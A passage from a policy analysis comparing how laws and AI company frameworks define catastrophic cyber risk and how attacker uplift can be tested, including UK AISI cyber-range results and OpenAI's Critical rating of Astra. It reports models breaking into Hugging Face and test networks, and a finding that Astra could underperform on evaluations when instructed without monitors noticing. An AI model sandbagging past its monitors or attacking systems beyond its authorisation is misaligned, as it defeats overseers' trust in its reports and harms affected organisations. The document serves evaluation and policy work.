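Anthropic's own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, uses the term "enumerated risk". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an October 2026 Reuters story based on Politico's reporting, gives the same figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The risk must come from a cyberattack, a model evading its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon.

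This list is shorter than the states', with no chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons and no murder, assault, extortion or theft. It may be broader on cyberattacks, because the reported wording has no condition on human oversight. If the draft's wording is simply "a cyberattack", it would cover attacks directed by people, without the uncertainty under the FRONTIER Act about what counts as a cyber weapon. But news summaries often drop qualifications, so the reported wording is only weak evidence that Anthropic meant to include attacks directed by people.

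Two other bills in Congress rely on capabilities. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would examine capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which models meet certain capability thresholds. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of those models would have to report dangerous discoveries, including capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

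A developer could compare its test results more directly with these descriptions than with a $1 billion figure. It would still need to know how serious a cyber threat has to be to count, or how much a model has to help before it "enables" an attack. The Commerce Department could answer such questions for the reporting bill by setting detailed thresholds, which is an advantage over writing a fixed definition into the law.

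### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the most advanced general-purpose models for "systemic risk". This risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the models.

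The EU definition combines capability with harm but puts no number on either. The only number is in a separate rule, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws.

The act's definition of a "serious incident" covers harm that has already happened, and its threshold is far lower. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If an AI system attacked a hospital's network and one patient died as a result, that could be a serious incident in the EU. The same attack would have to kill about fifty more people to reach New York's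 casualty figure.

The closest American term is "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois, it includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. It also includes loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The federal FRONTIER Act doesn't require death or injury. The Hugging Face incident, which caused no known injuries, would therefore be easier to classify as a loss of control under the federal bill than under the state laws.

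The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists cyber offence among four systemic risks that companies following its safety chapter have to assess, and describes it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model could contribute by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or by significantly increasing the impact of an attack, for instance by automating the search for software flaws.

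The first of these resembles the novice thresholds in company frameworks, and the second can cover help for experts. The code does not name an attacker tier for either, so it defines the risk by capability, with some elements of an actor-capability threshold. It also does not require that the model act without human oversight. The five criminals and their malware would fall within the code as long as the attack was sophisticated and large-scale.

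Under the code, companies then set their own tiers for each risk. They must define these tiers by model capabilities, though they can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Where tiers don't suit a particular risk, a company can use other criteria. A company could include a $1 billion loss in a tier, but it would normally also have to describe what the model can do.

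### The definitions compared

The table treats New York's amended law and Illinois's law together, because their definitions match each other and California's.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Money | Cyber wording | Human-oversight condition | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 bill | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None; an attack must amount to a listed kind of crime | "No meaningful human intervention" | "Caused or materially enabled", with a stricter test for harm by a human actor |
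| New York as amended, and Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Cyberattack" | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | "Materially contribute" |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Cyberattack", and help with a "cyber weapon" | For cyberattacks, but not for help with cyber weapons | "Materially contribute" |
| AEGIS draft, as reported | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A cyberattack | None reported | Not reported |
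| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | None | None | Risk specific to high-impact capabilities |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, with no figure | None, but covers disruption of critical infrastructure | None | Leads "directly or indirectly" to the harm |
| EU Code of Practice, cyber offence | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | None | Enables the attacks |

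The causal links these texts require between a model and a harm differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because none of the texts sets a minimum share of responsibility. "Materially enabled" in New York's 2025 bill arguably required that the model make the harm possible, or at least much more feasible. "Materially contribute" might not require that. The EU's "directly or indirectly" is looser still, but investigators apply it after an incident, when they can try to trace what the AI system did. A developer applying the American definitions before release has to predict both the attack and the model's part in it.

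The American laws let companies choose their own capability thresholds. In New York and Illinois, large developers must describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, but federal regulators would also set minimum standards for the frameworks. One company could set its threshold at a model that helps novices break into small businesses, and another at a model that can attack a power grid on its own. Both could argue that their threshold corresponds to a $1 billion attack, and neither state law gives a method for deciding which is right.

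## Which company thresholds name an attacker?

Amazon and Microsoft define their cyber thresholds by a type of attacker, such as someone with little skill. OpenAI and Meta mostly describe a task a model can do or a target it can break into. Google DeepMind refers to additional harm "at severe scale" without giving a figure, and Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's with the same test results.

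*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds. The table below covers all nine except xAI's. In the passage METR quotes, xAI reported that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional but gave no cyber threshold.

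The wording for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind comes from the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 comparison, and these companies may have revised their frameworks since. METR is the source for Magic, a startup that builds coding models, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The other entries draw on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and two versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

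| Company and date of wording | Operative words | What the threshold specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2026 | "Material uplift" that would let "a moderately skilled actor" find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Attacker and task |
| Microsoft (High), January 2026 | "Meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Attacker and task |
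| Microsoft (Critical), January 2026 | "Meaningful uplift to a low-skilled actor's ability" to exploit major vulnerabilities, or help that lets "a well-resourced and expert actor" use new strategies against hardened targets | Attacker, task and target |
| Magic, December 2025 | Cuts a "malicious expert actor" the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by "at least 10x"; a talented undergraduate has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure | Attacker, task and, in part, amount of help |
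| OpenAI (High), April 2025 | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Task and target |
| OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | Develops zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or carries out novel end-to-end attacks given "only a high level desired goal" | Task and target |
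| Meta, January 2026 | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software; "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud | Task, target and, for fraud, harm |
| G42, December 2025 | Automates "powerful cyber offensive operations" in a way that "could cause critical damage" | Task and harm |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm |
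| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" (a capability to investigate, with no formal threshold) | Task |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber entry | None |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it has kept using the old categories. It rated a model called Astra Critical in September, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports the same rating for a later model. The April 2025 definitions are therefore still the best guide to what the company means by High and Critical.

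Anthropic's entry in the Forum's comparison is out of date. Until February 2026, Anthropic listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed investigation, but had not decided on an exact threshold or matching safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage its developers' work, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic probably removed the cyber entry in February's version 3.0, which the version history from Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite. The same history covers the next three updates and does not mention cyberattacks. Anthropic may still be assessing cyber risk, because its regular risk reports can cover dangers beyond those in the table.

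### Attackers, tasks and targets

Amazon's threshold has all the parts of an uplift test: an attacker (someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking), a task, and a comparison with publicly available research and tools. A model can usually meet a threshold for moderately skilled attackers sooner than one for novices, because they need less help. For example, a computer science student could repair an exploit that almost works, but a novice could not. A model that writes such exploits might therefore be close to Amazon's threshold while still being useless to novices.

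Amazon's threshold is also narrow because the attacker must be able to find *new* vulnerabilities. If a model coached the same student through a well-known attack on a hospital that had not updated its software, the help would not seem to meet the threshold, however much damage the attack did.

Microsoft's levels rise with the seriousness of the attack. At Medium, the model helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing. At High, it helps someone of low to medium skill carry out destructive attacks, for instance by finding zero-days. At Critical, it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert beat strong defences. A model that helped a low-skilled attacker find a zero-day and shut down a water utility would appear to fit both High and Critical. This overlap matters if Microsoft requires stronger safeguards at Critical.

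OpenAI and Meta focus on automation. If a model can carry out an entire attack by itself, the skill of the person who starts it hardly matters, so there is less reason to specify an attacker. Meta does measure difficulty by human effort in one scenario, which concerns zero-days that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Other Meta scenarios require the model to do the work for "significantly less" than the same service costs on the black market. That standard assumes attackers can already buy the service and are limited mainly by money. If hiring a ransomware crew costs $50,000 and a model can do the job for $40,000, an evaluator would have to decide whether a 20% saving is significant. The answer could also change with black-market prices, even if the model stays the same.

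*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, calls OpenAI's High threshold vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, since models might make human hackers far more effective before they can automate the work. The wording partly answers the second objection, because OpenAI gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks. A model that let each hacker attack ten times as many companies could qualify without automating a complete attack. But this breadth makes it harder to say what falls outside the threshold, which supports the complaint about vagueness.

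Several companies whose cyber thresholds do not mention the attacker do describe one in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Anthropic to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. This may be because making a biological weapon still requires a person to do laboratory work, so that person's skill limits what the model can achieve. In a cyberattack, the model may be able to do all the work itself. However, this does not explain why a company would ignore the attacker when a model can only assist, a case that SB 53's cyber clause also appears to leave out.

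Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how specifically a threshold can define an attacker. It describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs that is trying to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. To meet the threshold, a model must replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise need. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A similar cyber threshold might describe a criminal group with $1 million that can attack power grids without recruiting one of the few specialists in grid control systems.

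Of the company thresholds, Google DeepMind's comes least close to describing what a model can do. It depends on expected harm, which is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its size. If a model added a 1% chance of an attack that cost $50 billion, it would add $500 million in expected harm. The Forum classes Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, but the wording is closer to a risk threshold without the numbers. According to METR, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main paths to severe harm and then defining the minimum capabilities a model would need. The cyber threshold does not list any of these capabilities, so evaluators first have to decide which ones would add enough harm.

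### Where the harm figures come in

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, its threshold for casualties is about 40 times SB 53's, and its financial threshold is about 200 times the law's. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of property damage would be five times the law's financial threshold but far below OpenAI's.

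The financial gap may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's threshold counts economic damage and SB 53's counts property damage. If an attack stopped card payments across a country for two weeks, shops could lose a huge amount of sales with very little property lost or damaged. Most of that cost might count toward OpenAI's threshold but not SB 53's.

OpenAI also uses its figures to help decide which areas of capability to track. For an area to qualify, there must be a plausible path to severe harm, tests must be able to measure capabilities closely related to that harm, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could achieve it with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI therefore considers the attacker when choosing what to track, even though its cyber thresholds do not mention one.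 Once OpenAI has chosen to track cyber risk, its evaluators apply the capability thresholds and do not have to show that a particular model could cause $200 billion of damage.

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. It has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for laws such as SB 53.

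Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says that it has not adopted any statutory definition of the term and that it handles SB 53's requirements elsewhere. The policy gives a benchmark for harm from novel chemical and biological weapons, an event with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, but no equivalent for a cyberattack.

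Of the company figures discussed here, only xAI's (100 deaths or $1 billion) are close to the legal ones. A company that bases its capability thresholds on OpenAI's or Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe might reasonably set them higher than one that bases them on SB 53's, though both would call the result a threshold for catastrophic cyber risk.

### From the attacker to the harm

A threshold about novices or zero-days needs an argument connecting it to large-scale harm. Companies argue that a model might let many more people carry out attacks, or that it might let the most skilled attackers do things they could not do before.

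OpenAI's two thresholds roughly match these arguments. At the High threshold, OpenAI is concerned that automation will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It considers novel operations the most serious threat because they are rare and hard to predict.

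Extra attacks by novices could do great damage in total without any one of them reaching SB 53's harm threshold for a single incident, but one attack by a state team on a power grid could reach it.

Most companies have concentrated on attackers with little skill. The Forum observes that frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups might be less of a concern because they may gain less from AI tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Neither reason is very reassuring, because a small gain may be enough for a team that already has most of what it needs, and state-backed groups vary in how much they care about norms.

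Microsoft's Critical level is an exception to the Forum's observation because it explicitly covers well-resourced experts. Magic's threshold is also an exception, though Magic is not a Forum member. Anthropic mentions users backed by "top-tier states", but it does so in its recommended safeguards for models that can automate AI research, and a specialized hacking model might never reach that threshold.

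Thresholds based on automation cover some of the danger from skilled attackers, since experts can use an automated hacking tool as easily as novices can. They work less well for models that need expert guidance. For example, a team of specialists might direct a model step by step until it finds a flaw in the software that controls a power grid. Microsoft's Critical level would probably apply. Amazon's threshold would not apply if the model could not help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge, and Meta's would not apply because the attack was not automated. OpenAI's High threshold might apply if the search for such flaws had been the team's main bottleneck. Whether Google DeepMind's threshold applied would depend on how much the model raised the expected harm.

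The Forum also leaves open how to treat cumulative uplift, meaning small amounts of help to many novices that together put defenders at a disadvantage. A company can test how much a model helps one novice, but the total also depends on how many novices use it. If a model enables one in every 100,000 users to carry out an attack they would not otherwise have managed, it adds one attacker if it has 100,000 users and 5,000 if it has 500 million. The model would get the same rating in both cases under a threshold that refers only to help for an individual.

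In its critique, AI Lab Watch is fairly unconcerned about this kind of misuse. It expects people to notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse happens, so the company could withdraw the model in time. This argument is reasonable for models that a company runs on its own servers, but a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The argument also applies best to thousands of novices, who will make mistakes and attract attention. A skilled team that quietly used a model for one large attack might give no early warning.

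### How much help is "significant"?

Amazon's threshold requires "material" uplift, Microsoft's "meaningful" uplift and Google DeepMind's "sufficient" uplift. Anthropic's old entry used "significantly". Jackson and colleagues object that companies don't define such terms, and the Forum suggests that companies try to agree on a definition.

Part of the difficulty is that there are several things to measure. The Forum describes the help that matters as a meaningful reduction in the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. A model might reduce one of these and not the others. Suppose that novices break into a practice network 5% of the time with ordinary tools and 10% of the time with a model, and that those who succeed take as long as before. One evaluator could call the model's help significant because the success rate doubled, while another could disagree because novices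 still fail 90% of the time.

Descriptions of the target are also vague. Several companies refer to "hardened" systems or "best practice" security, but the Forum notes that there is little agreement on what these terms mean. For example, if a model breaks into a network that has every software update installed but nobody watching for intruders, the target would count as hardened by some standards and easy by others.

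Magic's policy puts a number on uplift. Its threshold applies if a model cuts an expert's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less. An evaluator needs a reliable estimate of the original cost, which may be hard to get for attacks that few people have carried out. The same policy considers whether a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify what probability counts as substantial.

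xAI had a numerical limit for biology and chemistry, under which a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well the model refuses, which is easier to count than how much it would help an attacker. For cyberattacks, according to METR, xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing harmful requests and was still trying to identify steps in an attack that it could block.

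OpenAI and Anthropic use numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes making a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic refers to a doubling in the rate of progress. Both companies can observe their own research, but they have much less information about how attackers work, how often attacks fail and how much attacks cost. A number for cyber uplift would therefore rest on weaker evidence.

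Companies also give reasons for relying on judgement. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. A fixed test score can soon become unreliable, for example if the answers get into a model's training data. Anthropic declined to set a cyber threshold in its earlier policy, saying that by the time a model had the capability, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, perhaps because defenders were using similar capabilities to protect themselves. For these reasons the Forum recommends that companies weigh several kinds of evidence together. OpenAI did so in August 2026, when it cited both test results and expert assessments in concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

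This is a good argument against a single permanent number, but it doesn't justify leaving "significant" undefined until the results are in. By then the company has spent heavily on the model and has a commercial reason to find that the help was modest. It could keep a qualitative threshold and still publish, before each round of tests, what result it would treat as significant and why. It could later depart from that figure for good reasons, and outsiders could see that it had.

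Anthropic accepts that flexibility has a drawback, since "one actor's view" of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough. Outside reviewers would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would still need to agree on how much help to an attacker is too much.

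## Can attacker uplift be tested before release?

Evaluators can test what a model does by itself before release, and in 2026 they saw models take over increasingly well-protected practice networks without human help. Uplift is harder to test because evaluators have to compare people who use the model with similar people who don't. Published trials of this kind are hard to find for cyberattacks, so companies and governments mostly infer uplift from what the model can do alone, which works better for some attackers than for others.

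If a model completes an attack after a one-sentence instruction, almost anyone who can use the model could launch that attack. The result is good evidence of uplift for novices, provided they can get past the model's safeguards and couldn't get the same help from another tool. It is weaker evidence of uplift for a state team, which might have managed the attack without the model. The team might still save time, but a test of the model alone can't show how much.

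Evaluators learn less when a model fails a test than when it passes. If a model gets stuck at one step that a moderately skilled attacker could fix in ten minutes, it fails the test even though the two could complete the attack together. Testing the model alone could therefore miss the uplift that matters for a threshold like Amazon's.

### What models have done alone

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, sets these tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the Anthropic model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

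These exercises are easy to score, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't. But each tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the exercises are often unrealistic and poorly represent defenders who monitor a network. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a longer attack.

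One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability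 to attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges were small networks with weak defences, and their designers had built in a route that an attacker could follow. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Results published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
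|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
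| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but not how to do it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

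The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on defence, had reviewed the network's design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays an account that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. This suggests that the models found something that wasn't obvious to experts, but it isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because reviewing a design is different from spending days trying to break in.

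Even a novice attacker could afford these runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The low cost makes these results stronger evidence of uplift for novices.

Several features of the test weaken that inference. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop the models from helping with an attack. It had also set up the range incorrectly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models began with more access to internal systems than intended, though without login credentials. A real novice would first have to gain that access, perhaps with the model's help. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

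AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it noted that a person steering them might improve the results. The strongest published evidence on cyber capability in 2026 is therefore about models working alone.

### What tests with people can add

In expert red-teaming, skilled attackers use a model on a realistic problem and judge how much it helped. They can notice help that a score misses, such as a wrong answer that still gave them a useful idea. But they have to guess how they would have done without the model. Their judgements are also weak evidence of how much the model would help novices, who may not recognize a useful idea.

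Evaluators can run a controlled trial instead of guessing at uplift. They randomly assign similar people to work with the model or with only the other tools available, give both groups the same tasks and time, and compare the results. The difference between the groups is an estimate of uplift for that class of attacker on those tasks.

People have run uplift trials for cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues as an example. But published trials of offensive work from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, at least for the models companies now rate as most dangerous. Companies may have run trials privately.

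Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, ran a controlled study of defensive cybersecurity tasks. Of their 58 participants, 34 tried to identify phishing emails and 24 tried to detect intrusions. With a model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. This shows that a model can improve people's judgement on security tasks, but the study did not test whether a model helps people carry out an intrusion, which is a very different task.

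The same study found that participants kept some of the benefit when they went back to working alone. An uplift trial in which the same people work first with a model and then without it may therefore understate uplift, because participants can carry what they learned into the second round. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

Biology has more trials of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials published since 2023. A 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and an OpenAI trial the same year with 50 experts and 50 students found mild uplift at most. Later results were mixed. An eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic in 2025 found no evidence of uplift, but another trial found that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4. A 2026 study of 57 novices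 found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks.

These trials show that evaluators can measure uplift, and that a result from 2024 may not hold for a model from 2026. Because the trials differ in their tasks, participants and measures, comparing their results does not show how much models improved.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appears to be the study of 57 novices, has a design that would suit cyber risk well. It compares experts, novices without AI, novices with models, and models alone. Comparing the two groups of novices measures uplift. Comparing novices who have models with experts shows whether a novice can now do an expert's work, as many company thresholds require. If the model does better alone than with a novice, a test of novices would understate what an attacker could achieve by leaving the model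 to work by itself.

A trial also needs enough people. In the earlier example of novices whose success rate on a practice network rises from 5% to 10%, evaluators would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raised the success rate to 50%, about 15 people in each group would be enough. Small trials can therefore detect large uplift but will often miss modest uplift, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial is weak evidence that a model is safe. Evaluators could need fewer people if they counted the steps each person completed instead of recording only success or failure.

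Time is another obstacle. A company would have to recruit participants, give them days or weeks to learn, and repeat at least part of the trial if the model changed before release. The free tools used as a baseline also improve. In July 2026 AISI found that models anyone can download performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. A trial that compared a new model with free tools from several months earlier could overstate how much the new model adds.

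### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cyber risk. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no scores and did not say who the experts were or what they had assessed.

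OpenAI acted before it had settled the question. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

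On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, a secondary account, reports that the evidence included public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. It also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working exploits.

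A perfect score may partly reflect old flaws that the model had already seen in its training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, another secondary account, reports that Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The 39% is more relevant to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns flaws that nobody has reported. It could still be high enough to meet that definition, since an attacker may need only one new flaw, but OpenAI does not specify a passing score.

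Irregular, an outside security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. On individual tasks, Astra averaged 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

Irregular's finding isn't enough to determine whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly, because there is no shared standard for hardening. Both parts of OpenAI's Critical definition refer to hardened systems or targets, but OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". When OpenAI explained the designation in September, it described Astra's targets as "well-protected systems", and a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, may fall somewhere in between.

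OpenAI released the model and its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first announcement. The company had strengthened the model's safeguards in the meantime. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Most attackers would therefore have had access to a more restricted model than the one OpenAI assessed.

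The episode shows that a company can apply a capability threshold before release and take precautions while it is still unsure. It does not show that OpenAI tested attacker uplift, which its Critical definition does not require. Another evaluator might also have reached a different conclusion, because so much depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own evidence.

"Cannot rule out" is also an easier standard to meet than "meets the threshold". To rule out a dangerous capability, a company needs a test that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail. As models pass the hardest available tests, fewer such tests remain. Companies that use this standard may be unable to rule out Critical for any leading model, even if some of those models would fail in a real attack.

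Low scores may also become less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in an evaluation when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. This does not mean Astra underperformed in its cyber tests, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But a company that relied on a low score to rule out a capability would need some evidence that the model had performed as well as it could.

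### From a score to a threshold

Even an accurate score has to be connected to a threshold. AISI says its May results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how these abilities would work against defended systems.

Defenders are the most obvious thing missing from these tests. In early 2025, Ghanem described plans to include defensive tools in AISI's ranges, but in July 2026 AISI reported that its ranges still had no defensive tools, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual machines, but nobody watched the network or responded to the attack. Some protections that many companies use were also off because they did not work well in the simulation.

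The lack of defenders in test ranges matters because a model might get better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests, Astra averaged 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its other scores rose. If that pattern holds on real networks, well-staffed defenders might stop many attacks that succeed in a test range. Hospitals and small businesses whose networks nobody monitors at night would benefit much less.

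Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A test range without defenders can therefore overstate the danger to a bank but still be fairly realistic for a small manufacturer.

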